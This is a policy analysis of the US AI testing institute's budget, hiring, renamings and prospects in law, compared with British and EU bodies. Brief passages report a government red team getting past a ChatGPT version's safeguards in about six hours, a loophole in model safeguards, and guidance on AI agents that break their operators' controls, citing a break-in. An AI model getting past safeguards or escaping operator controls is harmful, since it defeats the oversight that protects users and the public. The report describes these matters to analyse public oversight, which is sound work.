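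IFP's cost model can also be used to estimate how many people each sum would pay for. It assumes that an employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support, and adds 10% for other overheads. It then adds 10% of that total for contracts and 8% for computing, bringing the cost to about $454,000 per employee.

| Figure | What it is | Per year | Total | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
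| Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Money Congress provided | Up to $10m | $10m | 22 |
| Operating budget, fiscal 2026 | Appropriation plus half the loan | $15m | $15m | 33 |
| H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027–2032 | Authorisation in a pending bill | $20m | $120m | 44 |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | Proposal to Congress | $27m | $27m | 59 |
| IFP's "equipped" centre | Think tank's estimate of need | $84m | – | 185 |
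| June 2026 draft, fiscal 2027–2029 | Authorisation in a draft bill | $100m | $300m | 220 |
| Obernolte's amendment, fiscal 2027–2032 | Authorisation, withdrawn | $100m | $600m | 220 |

On the same assumptions, the UK institute's £66 million would have paid for about 190 people, but it actually had about 250. The American headcounts may therefore be a little low, but not by enough to close the gap.

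The $300 million over three years and the $600 million over six both come to $100 million a year. FedScoop gives the yearly sum in the June draft, and Cybersecurity Dive gives the total. Obernolte offered the amendment to his own bill in committee, calling $20 million a year "insufficient", but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number, Roll Call reported. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill.

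The $120 million also slightly overstates what the centre could use. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) (H.R. 9363) has a five-year limit. If it became law in the last days of this Congress, it would lapse about three months into fiscal 2032, leaving the centre roughly $105 million. The bill's yearly ceiling is also lower than the president's request for 2027. Congress could appropriate more than it had authorised, although a House member could object under the chamber's rules.

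The wording of the existing appropriation gives the institute little protection. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the agreement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for the centre, so NIST could spend less on the centre and still follow Congress's instructions. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the operating budget will fall by a third unless Congress raises the appropriation. In November, five weeks into fiscal 2027, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the institute's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget.

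The administration could find more money without a new law. IFP points to NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. Roughly 70% of that is flexible, and IFP's $84 million estimate would take about 11% of the flexible part. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources. Congress's low appropriation is therefore only part of the reason the centre is small.

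Britain provided its £120 million without an AI bill. That was about $160 million at May's exchange rate, more than H.R. 9363 would authorise over six years. A later government could cut the money just as easily, but so far executive action has secured more funding than the attempt to legislate.

### Pay, hiring caps and departures

Pay scales don't explain why the American institute is so much smaller than the British one. Technical staff below senior leadership at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, and the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025.

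British officials reach that level through an allowance. Tech Nation's job advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* lists a top salary of £68,770 in base pay plus a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". Without the allowance, the institute's best-paid researchers would earn less than half as much. The EU AI Office has no comparable allowance. Its 2025 job postings offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 on rigid pay scales.

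All three bodies pay far less than AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Many of the UK institute's researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. The institute has hired well despite the pay gap, but it relies on people who can afford to earn less and may not want to do so for long.

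The Commission hires only EU citizens and is under informal pressure to balance nationalities. Its hiring takes months, and Transformer reports that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following September. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The UK's AI Security Institute can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles, but it says some posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level.

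H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules, with pay capped by reference to the vice president's salary. Fifteen people would be about a third of the staff that $20 million could support. The limit is carelessly drafted, because it applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also covers the centre's ordinary employees. A literal reader could therefore take 15 as the limit for the whole staff. Roll Call describes it as a cap on experts only, which is surely what the sponsors meant. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it. A Senate bill would extend NIST's existing authority to hire such experts through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

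An agency can get around a hiring cap through secondments, in which another employer lends it staff for a fixed period. Other federal agencies can lend people to the US institute without charge, and an existing law lets universities and some other outside bodies do so too. IFP considers these arrangements too piecemeal to support even a minimal centre. They also raise security questions, which is presumably why the Senate bill includes rules and audits for temporary fellows from outside the government.

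Public evidence about departures is patchy. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. The institute has lost other staff since then, but ABC News doesn't report where they went. At least two people moved from the EU AI Office to the UK institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from the UK institute to the EU office. So public bodies are competing with each other, as well as with companies, for the same few specialists.

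### Whether a small budget makes a body dependent

A body that can't afford its own experts and computing has to accept a company's account of what a model can do, or borrow the means to check it. IFP says industry knows far more than government because companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret. In the United States, some critics fear that the institute's findings could be softened to suit the industry. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, perhaps because it wants a competent tester, or because it prefers a well-funded tester to a regulator.

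Company support is already part of British plans. The government is spending £100 million on a new AI biosecurity lab, separate from the institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it won't be judging its donors' products, but support on this scale gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with both companies. The UK government also says Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits to researchers funded through the institute's Alignment Project. In the United States, IFP recommends creating a foundation to support NIST with money from industry and philanthropies, which would ease the shortage of money but increase the risk of dependence on donors.

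More public money would reduce this kind of dependence, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model, which only the developer can provide. A testing body can pay for a released model like any other customer, just as America's road-safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. The UK institute, the best funded of the three bodies in the table, depends on developers for early access just as the American one does. Its researchers also receive no information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star, although the institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts may be partly true, since a tester could have some insight into a company's methods without seeing the details of training.

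British ministers reply that cooperation works better than compulsion would. In a June 2026 exchange published by UK Parliament, a minister said that developers respect the institute and that this "is why it has early access". An exchange a month earlier included the claim that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to engage with all the frontier companies. The strongest evidence for the ministers' view is the institute's access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The American agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access weeks after the release.

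A company under a legal order can hand over the model and the listed documents and do nothing more, while one that wants the tester's help may lend engineers to explain how the safeguards work and will probably fix what the tester finds. The institute's red team attacks models to find their weaknesses and shares the results with the companies. It got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

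Anthropic's reported refusal in September is one difficulty for the ministers' argument, and funding is another. If developers cooperate because they respect the institute's staff, access depends on hiring such staff, and a body with $10 million a year can't hire many. With a legal right of access, officials could still work informally with companies most of the time and rely on the right when a company refused.

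The EU is the first place where voluntary access and a legal right of access can be compared directly. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency while access was still voluntary. The Office's two enforcement units, with 71 people between them, now have a legal right of access that their British counterparts lack, but fewer specialists to use it.

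## Keeping the body alive: the US institute under two presidents

The US institute has funding for a few dozen staff and tests only the models that companies agree to share. Joe Biden's Commerce Department opened it in November 2023, and Donald Trump's has kept it but renamed it twice. Political scientists' counts of how often American agencies survive a change of administration suggest that the institute's odds were fairly poor.

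### How long federal agencies last

Herbert Kaufman began the counting of agency closures with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 organisations he listed inside most federal departments in 1923, 27 (about 15%) had gone by 1973. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out agencies that both opened and closed between those years.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed the agencies created since 1946 and found that 62% had ended by 1997. The raw count in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* is 251 of 426, or 59%. Lewis estimated the risk that an agency still operating would close in a given year and looked for conditions that raised it. Political turnover was one of the most important, with agencies more likely to close once their opponents had gained power. Two of the agencies that ended, the National Biological Service and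 the Office of Technology Assessment, closed after Republicans won Congress in 1994.

Age also matters to an agency's survival. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, modelled politicians as learning slowly about the agencies they create. A new agency may defy its creators or do its job badly, but closing one is hard to reverse and replacing it costs money, so politicians wait for evidence before they act. In the federal data, the risk of termination rose to a peak five years after creation and then fell. It was lower when deficits were high, and when the president's party did not control Congress.

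*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked the federal domestic programmes, rather than agencies, set up between 1971 and 2003. Congress was more likely to end or shrink a programme when the balance between the parties was different from when the programme was enacted.

A body created by executive action looks vulnerable on most of this evidence. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis) found that such bodies are less insulated from the president, and *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) found that insulated agencies last longer. The US institute had no statute and no fixed term for its director, and the Commerce Secretary could have closed it with a memo. The administration that created it left office after fourteen months. Its fifth anniversary, when Carpenter and Lewis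 would expect the risk of closure to peak, falls in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

More encouragingly, the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 will bring divided government, which was associated with a lower risk. *After Enactment* offers little guidance either way, because Congress never established the institute in law. The base rates apply only loosely to a small centre inside an agency that dates from 1901.

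### From safety institute to CAISI

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the institute two days later. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) credits the order with establishing it. But the order's text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assigns work on testing standards to the Commerce Secretary and NIST and does not name the institute.

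Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This ended developers' duty to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. That duty was the closest the federal government had come to a power to demand information from frontier developers. Although the presidential policy behind the institute had gone, it stayed open under a new secretary because it rested on a separate decision by the department.

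In August 2024, during the institute's first year, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let it test their models. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute later evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its UK counterpart and had a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations.

The institute's future was uncertain for the next few months. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left for Anthropic, and the administration did not include the institute in its delegation to the Paris AI summit in February. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of a press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Five days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The final name omitted the word "safety", which the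 draft had kept and the British government had dropped in February.

At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Lutnick described the institute he wanted as a place where someone could find out whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In June, NIST (2025) confirmed that the institute would stay inside the agency and be industry's main point of contact with the government on testing.

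Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as the same core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties and from industry. The group wanted the institute to last, so it had good reason to describe the change that way in public, but MacKenzie's account proved mostly accurate over the next eleven months.

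### Five developers under agreement

On 5 May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued, although NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the parties had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

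The agreements cover tests before and after release, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. Developers often supply versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who sees only the public version may measure how well the model refuses a dangerous request instead of whether it could carry one out.

The institute, founded under a Democratic administration, now had agreements with five leading American developers under a Republican one. This was probably partly because it had found work the new administration valued. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation reporting that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had security weaknesses and fell short of American models. Lewis's finding concerns agencies whose opponents gain power, but by the spring of 2026 the institute had few obvious opponents left in the government.

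Its leadership was less settled. Axios noted that Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, had reportedly lost the director's job after four days. Chris Fall replaced him shortly before the May agreements. Around April, Lutnick had also invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the institute.

### Executive Order 14409

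On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order, which covers voluntary reviews of new frontier models, does not mention the institute. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that protects critical infrastructure, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. The three agencies must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST.

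The agencies set a threshold of cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". A developer that has volunteered can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Under the order, none of this can be read as authority for compulsory licensing or approval.

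There is a decent case for giving this work to security agencies. A realistic test of a model's hacking ability may use secret vulnerabilities or copies of sensitive systems, and the NSA has people who know both. The institute's mission covers only unclassified evaluations, even though its May agreements allow classified testing.

The arrangement has its own weaknesses. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubts that the agencies have the capacity. CISA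 had lost a third of its staff, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little of the expertise needed to lead on AI.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, without waiting for the new process. The Brennan Center says the bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards. The department's specialist AI testers had no power to restrict a model. The bureau's power was strong, but it was written for other technologies and could be used only on foreigners, not Americans.

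### The pause in publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The institute would still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work the institute was already doing. A White House spokeswoman didn't deny the pause and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

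Officials were reportedly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold some results, since a detailed report on what a model can break into could help attackers. It is a weaker reason to stop publishing altogether, because testers can describe a model's overall ability without explaining how to exploit it.

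Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models through its work on DeepSeek. He supported the NSA's new role and asked the White House to let the two bodies work together and to let the institute publish "to the extent possible".

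The institute did resume publishing, at least in part, and on 17 July it released its review of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. Nothing public shows whether Budd's letter had any influence.

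This was a fairly easy report for the administration to allow, because it concerned a Chinese product that anyone could already test. Reports on American models are a better measure of the institute's freedom, but there is less evidence about them. NIST's list of AI news has one later item that might count, on joint work with the UK institute, between the May and October entries. The two larger autumn publications were guidance documents that do not assess a particular model.

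NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. It covers cases in which an agent takes a significant action that breaks its operator's controls, without instructions from the operator or an attacker, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It advises companies to check their containment before they let agents resume work, to notify the government and to share information publicly. In November, NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring "uplift", or how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

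Two of the agencies that took over classified testing wrote the October document jointly with the institute, which is good evidence that the institute still has a role alongside them. The document also covers loss of control over AI, a central worry of the people who called for a safety institute in 2023, although the institute's name and the president both avoid the word "safety".

### A third name and the Super Intelligence Force

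The latest name came from an executive order in the autumn that told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law allows. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence therefore covers the same systems as before, though its name suggests far more advanced ones.

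On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Force's leaders as Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and talk to companies and the public. It builds on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House the week before.

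The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government of hacks, breaches and similar problems.

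The Force is a coordinating body that can't test a model or fine a company, although the Federal Trade Commission can still use its own powers. But the Force could weaken the institute, whose mission makes it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. A developer with a dangerous model may now deal with the NSA about the threshold, Michael's system about incidents and Clayton about the accord.

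On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Neither the White House nor the department commented that day, and the report did not name the three officials.

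Like the UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office, this could help warnings reach the top of government. But if it went ahead, the institute's senior staff would answer to Cairncross, who had helped to stop its publications in June. The institute, a small body in Maryland, would also have fewer of its leaders on site. Howell and Lewis's work on insulation fits this case better than the studies of agency deaths do. Gaining control of the institute did not require abolishing it, and none of these changes required asking Congress.

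### Attempts to put the institute into law

Members of both parties have tried to write the institute into law since 2024. That July the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have done so under the original name, the AI Safety Institute. In September, before Trump won the election, the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would have put a similar centre inside NIST but dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Neither bill reached a floor vote before that Congress ended.

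Obernolte's second attempt, H.R. 9363, passed the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June 2026, the day before Budd wrote his letter. Roll Call reported that the committee approved most of that day's bills unanimously, including measures on AI training and on tracking AI flaws, and that only two drew a single opponent each, so the vote is weaker evidence of strong support than it looks. The bill has not had a floor vote and will lapse in January without one.

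For five years, the bill would prevent a Commerce Secretary from closing the institute, which no secretary has tried to do. It would do much less about the events of 2026. The institute's staff would still work for the Commerce Secretary and the president, who could tell them to hold back a report unless the law required them to publish it. The White House could also still borrow the institute's officials. Congress would have to write a duty to publish, or a fixed term for the director, into the law. The Brennan Center goes further and notes that only Congress could establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models.

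Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies face the greatest risk of termination five years after creation. The five-year limit in H.R. 9363 would make Congress decide whether to keep the institute at the same age, counted from the date of the law. If Congress did nothing, the institute would lose its legal basis, whereas today it would stay open.

### The founding mission and the present one

The table compares the mission on the institute's website today with the purpose the Commerce Department described when it announced the institute in 2023 and the strategy the institute published in May 2024.

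| Subject | Founding texts, 2023–24 | Present mission |
|---|---|---|
| Overall role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Serve as industry's main point of contact for testing and research |
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Evaluations | Evaluate the most advanced models | Unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
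| AI-generated content | Standards for telling whether content is authentic | Not mentioned |
| Outside researchers | Test environments for studying new risks and known harms | Agreements with private developers and evaluators |
| Foreign AI | Not a separate task | Compare American and adversary systems, track the spread of foreign ones and look for backdoors |
| Other agencies | Support coordination on AI safety | Develop tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
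| Abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and secure American dominance of standards |

Most of the change came in June 2025. The current page repeats the lines that ETCentric reproduced that month almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The third name changed hardly anything in the mission except its vocabulary.

The rows on evaluations and standards show the most continuity. Frontier testing was the institute's central task at the start and still is, though it now covers a narrower set of dangers. The words "demonstrable risks" could exclude harms that testers can't yet show in a laboratory, although the October guidance on uncontrolled agents suggests that staff have not read them very strictly. The rows on foreign AI and work abroad show a sharper break. The institute set out to share safety methods with other governments,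 and now it also has the job of opposing their regulation. The international network survives, but it too has lost the word "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST lists it as having published key practices for evaluations.

The consortium kept "AI Safety Institute" in its name for almost a year after the institute had dropped it. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

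### Scoring the six marks of durability

| Mark | November 2023 to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open throughout, without a statute | Kept |
| Name | Three names, plus one that got no further than a draft | Lost |
| Host department | NIST throughout, with a growing White House role in its management | Mostly kept |
| Leadership | Kelly left in early 2025, Burns reportedly lasted four days, Fall took over in 2026 | Lost |
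| Budget | About $10 million at the start and about the same now | Kept, but very small |
| Mission | Frontier testing kept, work on content and known harms dropped, foreign AI added | Partly kept |

The institute still exists, which is better than predicted, but not by much. About four in ten of the agencies in Lewis's data were still open in 1997. One agency surviving for three years isn't enough to show that the risks were overstated, and the institute hasn't reached its fifth year.

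The institute's purpose has to be judged separately, because its founders wanted several things from it. They wanted the government to know what the most advanced models could do, and the institute has done this well. It now has agreements with five developers, up from two, and has finished dozens of evaluations. The founders also wanted the public and outside researchers to learn from its work. The institute now publishes in full on Chinese models and offers general advice to everyone, but it can apparently lose permission to publish if a White House official orders it. The founders also expected it to lead the government's work on frontier model safety, but since June the NSA has decided which models matter most for cyber risk, and the Force coordinates policy from above.

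An agency's work can also continue after the agency closes. Lewis counts the National Biological Service as a terminated agency, but many of its scientists went on doing similar work inside the US Geological Survey. If the NSA's classified benchmarks are rigorous, the NSA could continue much of what the institute's founders wanted in 2023, even if the institute shrank to a few people writing guidance. Outsiders would find this hard to check because the results would be secret.

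## Which explanations fit the cases

Lewis's counts show how likely an agency is to survive, but they don't explain why one proposal leads to an agency and another fails in committee. Political scientists have offered general explanations, and lobbyists and journalists have added others. None of the seven tested here fits every case.

### Veto players

George Tsebelis set out the best-known account of political deadlock in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group who must agree before a policy can change. A new policy passes only if every veto player prefers it to the existing one. Adding a player can shrink the set of policies that can pass but never enlarge it, and the set usually shrinks as the players' preferences move apart. A player whose views fall between those of two others does not shrink the set, so counting committees and chambers overstates how hard it is to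 pass a law.

The theory predicts many failures in Washington, and there have been many. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reported that the Senate also blocked a bill that month from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy's bill centered on a shutdown mechanism in AI systems, not a new regulator, so proposing an agency can't be the only reason AI bills are stopped.

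Britain is the obvious counterexample to Tsebelis's theory. Labour had the votes to pass its promised law on frontier developers but never introduced it. Tsebelis can answer that his theory describes what a government can change, and that a government may not want to make every change it can.

The EU is a second apparent counterexample, because its AI law needed the support of the Commission, the Parliament and a large majority of national governments, yet it produced a regulator with five of the six powers. All three institutions preferred one European law to a set of national ones, so veto players' views of the status quo may matter more than their number. In the United States, safety advocates can accept the status quo because states are already regulating.

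### Events

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government, mostly about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon found that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately. Sometimes a crisis or an election brings them together and opens a "policy window". The window soon closes, so it benefits people who already have a proposal ready.

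ChatGPT's release fits this explanation well. European legislators were already negotiating an AI law, so they could add rules for general-purpose models to it when demand for them grew after the release.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the crisis explanation badly. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it when sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Her colleague Suhas Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could "actually pass this Congress". Despite the crisis, a finished text and sponsors from both parties, neither chamber voted on the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition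 to regulation.

But Kingdon was explaining what gets onto the agenda, and the break-in probably mattered for that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills under consideration by 4 December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The break-in doesn't fully explain these bills, because the July bill already let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, and its sponsors had been revising it for seven weeks when the news broke.

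A bigger weakness is that policy windows are easy to identify in hindsight. An analyst can say that an event opened a window if a law followed, or that something was missing if none did.

### Opponents who help design the agency

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that American agencies are not designed to work well. Opponents who can't defeat a bill bargain over its details, and they ask for divided authority, slow procedures and easy court challenges. Supporters make things worse by writing rigid rules, because they fear how the next government would use any discretion. His examples include the workplace safety law of 1970, under which one department writes the standards, a research institute in another studies the hazards, and a separate commission hears appeals.

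Industry pressure explains California's SB 1047 well, since Wiener spread the work of his proposed division among other offices to placate the industry. H.R. 9363 looks similar, with its five-year limit and its ban on using companies' information to regulate them, but no public record shows that opponents asked for either.

In the EU, three governments fought the duties on general-purpose models in late 2023, but the deal that followed gave the Commission more enforcement power than any institution had proposed. Opponents who focus on the rules may pay less attention to who enforces them.

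Moe and Michael Caldwell extended the argument to parliamentary systems in 1994. A British majority can repeal whatever the last one passed, so a statute protects an agency less than it would in the United States, and the agency's supporters have less reason to insist on one. That helps explain why governments of two parties have left the UK institute without a statute. It doesn't explain why Labour promised one, and British governments do set up some regulators by statute, such as Ofcom, which covers broadcasting and online safety.

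### Companies, rival agencies and rival countries

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. If he is right, proposals for an AI agency should pass when the leading companies want one. Anthropic endorsed California's second bill, which imposed much weaker duties than the first, and it passed. But OpenAI and Microsoft called for licences in 2023, and no licensing bill followed.

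"Industry" is also too broad a category here. The June draft offered companies preemption, which many of them want, but the Washington Examiner reported industry objections to what one critic called the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies value their autonomy and resist rivals that take over their tasks, which is why existing agencies might obstruct a new one. Executive Order 14409 fits the prediction that a new body loses work to established ones, because it gave the classified testing of models to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA. New York doesn't fit, since an established regulator there took in the new AI office.

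There is little direct evidence for or against the idea that existing regulators resist new agencies. British ministers have argued for relying on existing regulators more vocally than the regulators themselves have, but agencies usually fight over territory in private, so resistance could matter more than the record suggests.

The foreign competition explanation, which comes mostly from politicians and companies, is that governments go easy on AI because strict rules would send business abroad or let China win. It fits France and Germany, which opposed binding European rules while their own AI companies were trying to catch up. But competition with China helped save the US institute, which won favour with the Trump administration partly by testing Chinese models. Rivalry between countries seems to hurt proposals for regulators and help testing bodies.

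It doesn't always weaken regulation either. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel described a "California effect", in which strict rules in a large market spread because companies find it easier to meet one standard everywhere. New York's final RAISE Act, which copied most of California's duties, is a modest example.

### Majorities in the polls

Polls in 2025 and 2026 found large majorities for AI rules.

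| Poll | Finding | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, published April 2025 | 58% of US adults worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI; 21% worried more that it would go too far | In July the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws but passed no federal rules in its place |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, published March 2025 | 72% of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | The government introduced no AI bill |
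| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 80% of US adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed | In December Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws |
| Reuters, October 2026 | Most US voters thought the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough | The House had left for its election recess without acting |
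| Alliance for Secure AI, just before the November 2026 elections | 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety | Sponsors published stronger bills, with no floor votes by early December |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | 91% of Americans thought the US should establish safety guardrails | The same |

The Reuters finding comes from Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), and the Quinnipiac finding comes from Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI campaigns for AI safety and ran its own poll, so its figure deserves less weight.

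None of these poll questions asked people to choose between a new agency and existing regulators. Almost anyone can support "guardrails", and Trump said in November that he didn't mind them. The polls therefore show that people want some kind of rules, but they give almost no evidence about who people think should enforce them.

Popular ideas often fail in Congress. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public preferences with federal policy on 1,779 questions between 1981 and 2002. When 80% of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time. Average citizens had little influence once the study accounted for the views of wealthy people and organised interest groups.

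Public opinion had its clearest effect on the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which failed in a Republican Senate. Voters and governors were defending existing laws, so they only needed Congress to do nothing. Creating a regulator requires Congress to act, and majority public support for one has achieved little.

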